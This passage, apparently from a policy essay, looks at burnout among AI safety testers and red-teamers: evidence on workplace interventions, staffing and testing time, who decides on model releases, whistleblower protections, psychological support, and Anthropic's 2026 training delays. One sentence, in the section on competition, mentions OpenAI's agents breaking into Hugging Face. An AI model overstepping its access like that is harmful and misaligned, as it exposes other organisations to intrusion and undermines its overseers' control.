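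Later reviews agree that changing the work helps a little, but they disagree about whether it helps more than programmes aimed at individuals. Bes, Shoman and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational interventions and occupational burnout*, found that burnout fell by 0.44 standard deviations with changes in workload and by 0.54 with programmes that combined organisational and individual approaches. Each figure rests on only two studies. One of the workload studies raised staffing by 50% at four clinics, which few employers would do. Only three of the 13 studies in the review were randomised, and Bes and colleagues rated the overall evidence as very low quality. *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment*, an overview of earlier reviews, reached a firmer conclusion that organisational changes reduce burnout. But two of the reviews it covered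 compared organisational and individual approaches directly and reached opposite conclusions. *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers*, from 2026, found consistent benefits from individual programmes and too little good research on organisational ones.

Panagioti and colleagues' result is therefore a weak reason to expect that changing the work will reduce exhaustion more. The case for changing the work is stronger when the aim is good decisions. A mindfulness course may calm a tester who has forty seconds per case, but more staff or a later launch would give the tester time to read the evidence.

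Some pressure will remain whatever an employer does. *Psychosocial interventions for managing occupational stress and burnout among medical doctors* makes this point about doctors, who can work shorter hours but will still make life-and-death decisions. People who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon are in the same position.

### Hours, staffing and time to test

A limit on hours works only if the company also hires people or drops tasks, as the trials of doctors' shifts suggested. Six testers working 60 hours a week supply 360 hours. If the company caps the week at 45 hours, they supply 270, so it needs two more testers or a quarter fewer tests. If it does neither, time pressure replaces the long hours, because each tester has to do in 45 minutes what used to take an hour.

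Guaranteed recovery means time off that can't be cancelled for a launch, such as a free week after each release. *An urgent call to address work-related psychosocial hazards and improve worker well-being* reports that an overview of reviews found strong evidence for changes to working hours, although this evidence covers many occupations and kinds of schedule.

A testing team also needs some spare capacity. Suppose suspicious findings arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to investigate. A standard formula from queueing theory, which treats the team as a single investigator, gives the average time before anyone starts on a new finding:

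wait = t × u / (1 − u)

where t is the average time it takes to investigate one finding and u is the share of the time that the team is busy. If t is half a day, findings wait an average of two days when the team is busy 80% of the time, and nine and a half days when it is busy 95% of the time. The second team looks more efficient. But if the company allows a week for testing, many of that team's findings will still be waiting when the week ends.

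A minimum testing period protects testers from delays earlier in the project. Suppose a company plans three weeks of testing before a fixed launch date, and training finishes 12 days late, leaving testers nine days. If the company had guaranteed three weeks, the launch would move by 12 days instead. The guarantee means little unless the three weeks start when testers receive the version the company intends to release, and restart if developers change the model substantially. People may also come to treat the end of the third week as proof that the model is safe, so the company still needs a written condition for postponing the release.

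### Who decides on a release?

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years. In 2024, after resigning, he published principles for companies racing to build powerful AI. He had been thinking about them since OpenAI drafted its rules for catastrophic risks. The first draft did not specify whether the company would release a model placed in its highest risk category. A senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such models, and OpenAI made one. But the chief executive still had the main say over whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the company's safety advisers.

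Saunders expected the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who had misjudged the risks or did not believe in them. The threat of being sued would do little to stop such a person, because they don't expect to cause harm. Saunders therefore wanted people who make dangerous decisions to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and to impose serious risks on others only when there is overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.

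One reader thought that a very broad audience would push decision-makers towards whatever everyone can agree on, and that a small, trusted group would judge better if a wider public could watch how it worked. Auditors work roughly this way. Another reader objected to Saunders's suggestion that the benefits should perhaps be ten times the harms, because that would stop most responsible companies from doing anything risky. Saunders dropped the figure and instead proposed requiring something like a 95% chance of doing more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias. Both are reasonable objections about how many people should decide and how strict they should be, but neither justifies leaving the decision to people whose shares gain value from a launch.

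A more serious difficulty is that insiders know the most about the model, while a reviewer who gains nothing from a release may refuse too easily. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an executive would approve 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. The company adds a reviewer who can delay a release and would approve 90% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of dangerous models that get through falls from 80% to 32%, but the share of safe models delayed rises from 5% to 14.5%. If the reviewer relies on a summary by the executive's staff, the two will make more of the same mistakes, and more dangerous models will get through.

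The reviewer could come from outside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI then made a similar commitment. He thinks the access at both companies has fallen short of what they promised because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

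Outside reviewers have less to gain from a launch, but they can still be held to its deadline. The AISI staff who reportedly went on sick leave because of stress were testing other organisations' models on tight schedules. A minimum testing period should therefore cover outside reviewers too.

### Raising concerns and changing jobs

A protected way to raise concerns needs a named person who must reply by a set date, a second route outside the company, and a guarantee that the employee will not lose their job or shares. Saunders said that without such protection, OpenAI could have fired a safety adviser who disagreed with a release, then used the adviser's shares to obtain a promise of silence. OpenAI has since withdrawn the terms that would have let it use shares this way. Saunders also wanted the law to protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law yet.

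Staff objections can change a release decision. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The case doesn't show whether a formal channel helped, and nobody can count the concerns staff kept to themselves.

Rotation moves people between tasks or teams before the work wears them down. It can also bring in someone who did not approve the earlier models and so has less reason to defend them. But newcomers know less about the work, and information gets lost in handovers. If testers work in pairs and only one of each pair moves at a time, the one who stays can tell the newcomer why the last test failed.

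### Psychological support

Some testing is upsetting in itself. *Red-teamers* attack a model to find its weaknesses, which can mean spending a day writing as a white supremacist would. Pendse and colleagues at Northwestern University and Microsoft argue that playing such a role can do more harm than seeing the results. They cite reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers. They also describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text.

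How often red-teaming causes lasting harm is unknown. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on its psychological effects, and red-teamers in an early study by Anthropic felt positive about the work. Pendse and colleagues looked instead at how people in comparable jobs protect themselves:

| Profession | What the job shares with red-teaming | Safeguards that red-teamers could borrow |
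|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing harmful people | A routine for stepping out of the role; talking it over with colleagues; a separate account or computer profile for the role |
| Therapists | An endless supply of suffering | Varied assignments |
| Conflict photographers | Recording disturbing material | Personal limits on exposure; a written list of one's own warning signs |
| Content moderators | Repetition | Paid peer supporters; smaller images and no sound |

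Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy from other jobs and didn't test any of these safeguards on red-teamers. The evidence from those jobs is also mixed. Content moderators who talked to colleagues tended to be less distressed, but those who used mental health services did not, possibly because the most distressed people are the most likely to seek help. Pendse and colleagues also suggest, as a hypothesis for researchers to test, that red-teamers in better mental health would find more weaknesses, because stress can reduce creativity.

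Moderators were often wary of counsellors because they feared that their employer would hear what they said. Testers are also bound by confidentiality agreements, which Pendse and colleagues point out usually cover the weaknesses testers discover but may not cover their feelings. A tester could therefore tell a therapist about nightmares after a week of coaxing poisoning advice out of a model, without explaining how they got the advice. This is harder if the tester is worried about a specific finding.

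An employer could solve most of this with a written exception that lets staff discuss their work with a licensed therapist. The usual professional confidentiality would apply, and the employer would receive no names or notes. It is unclear how many AI companies' agreements now prevent such conversations. Therapy also shouldn't be where safety concerns end up, because a therapist can't postpone a release.

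Rethink Wellbeing offers free group programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its operations lead says earlier groups suggest a gain of four to eight productive hours per week. That is a very large effect for a peer-led course, and the claim came without a comparison group, which matters because people tend to sign up when they are struggling and many would have recovered somewhat anyway. Participants were mostly effective altruists from many fields, not AI testers.

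Evidence on similar training for health workers is more modest. *Futureproofing the healthcare workforce in Europe* describes a review of 44 randomised trials, which found that resilience training reduced stress and depression but not anxiety. A second review, of 117 trials, found that stress fell most in programmes that dealt with both its source and people's response to it. Both reviews rated the certainty of their evidence as low.

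### Steps that buy time

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced several steps that could give some of its staff more time. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable, though safety and security research can start at once.

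Anthropic delayed the training to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The waiting period is a first step towards limiting how quickly AI systems help build their successors. These measures were not meant to relieve stressed employees.

The reasons behind *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, were similar. More than 1,100 people had signed it when it came out, according to a headline listed by The AI Daily Brief. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability appears. The letter asks for the means to slow down,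 so it did not itself give testers more time.

Whether Anthropic's steps relieve strain depends on whose deadlines moved. Pausing general release should help people who test finished models, because they no longer have to finish by a launch date. It could add to the strain on people improving the safeguards, because the company's next release now depends on their work. The training delay gives security staff six more weeks, but they also have a long list of things to finish by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security problems and is moving over 100 more employees to safety and security projects. The extra people should eventually lighten the load, but experienced staff first have to spend time training them.

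The 14-day wait could create a new deadline. If everyone expects capabilities research to begin on day 15, a tester who finds something strange on day 13 has two days to explain it. The training delay is better designed in this respect, because Amodei said he would extend it if safety progress was not good enough by January.

Critics think these steps are too small or too hard to check. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If the most dangerous systems are six generations away, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 12 weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date, and notes that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Verification matters a great deal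 to rivals and governments but less for strain, because employees know whether their own deadlines moved.

### Does a company that slows down alone lose?

The usual objection is that rivals will overtake any company that slows down by itself. According to WPXI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay could use up almost half of its lead. WPXI also reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay could now lose as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. These figures are upper limits, because a company can continue other research while a training run waits.

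Anthropic has already taken a longer delay. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it held back its Mythos model for four months in 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, so the objection is right that slowing down loses ground. But in November the company completed the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic is also just one rich company near the front of the race, and holding back a finished model slows progress less than not training one. A company with a smaller lead or less money might not recover.

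Amodei answers the objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by arguing that rivals copy good practices, partly because they compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices afterwards. OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators fits this account, though OpenAI had other reasons to act after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The same competition could improve working conditions if experienced testers chose employers that guaranteed them enough time.

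His other reply is that the law should bind every leading company, so that none loses by being careful. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related point to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His concern was safety, but predictability would also help staff. A team can plan holidays and hiring around a 60-day wait that applies to every model, but not around a pause that its chief executive announces in November and may extend in January.

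The objection applies only to measures that delay a launch. Giving the release decision to someone without a bonus at stake takes no extra time unless that person finds a problem. Hiring more testers may save time. Work that takes 12 testers three weeks would take 18 testers two weeks if they could divide it perfectly. They can't divide all of it, because a test in which an agent works for ten days takes ten days however many people are watching.
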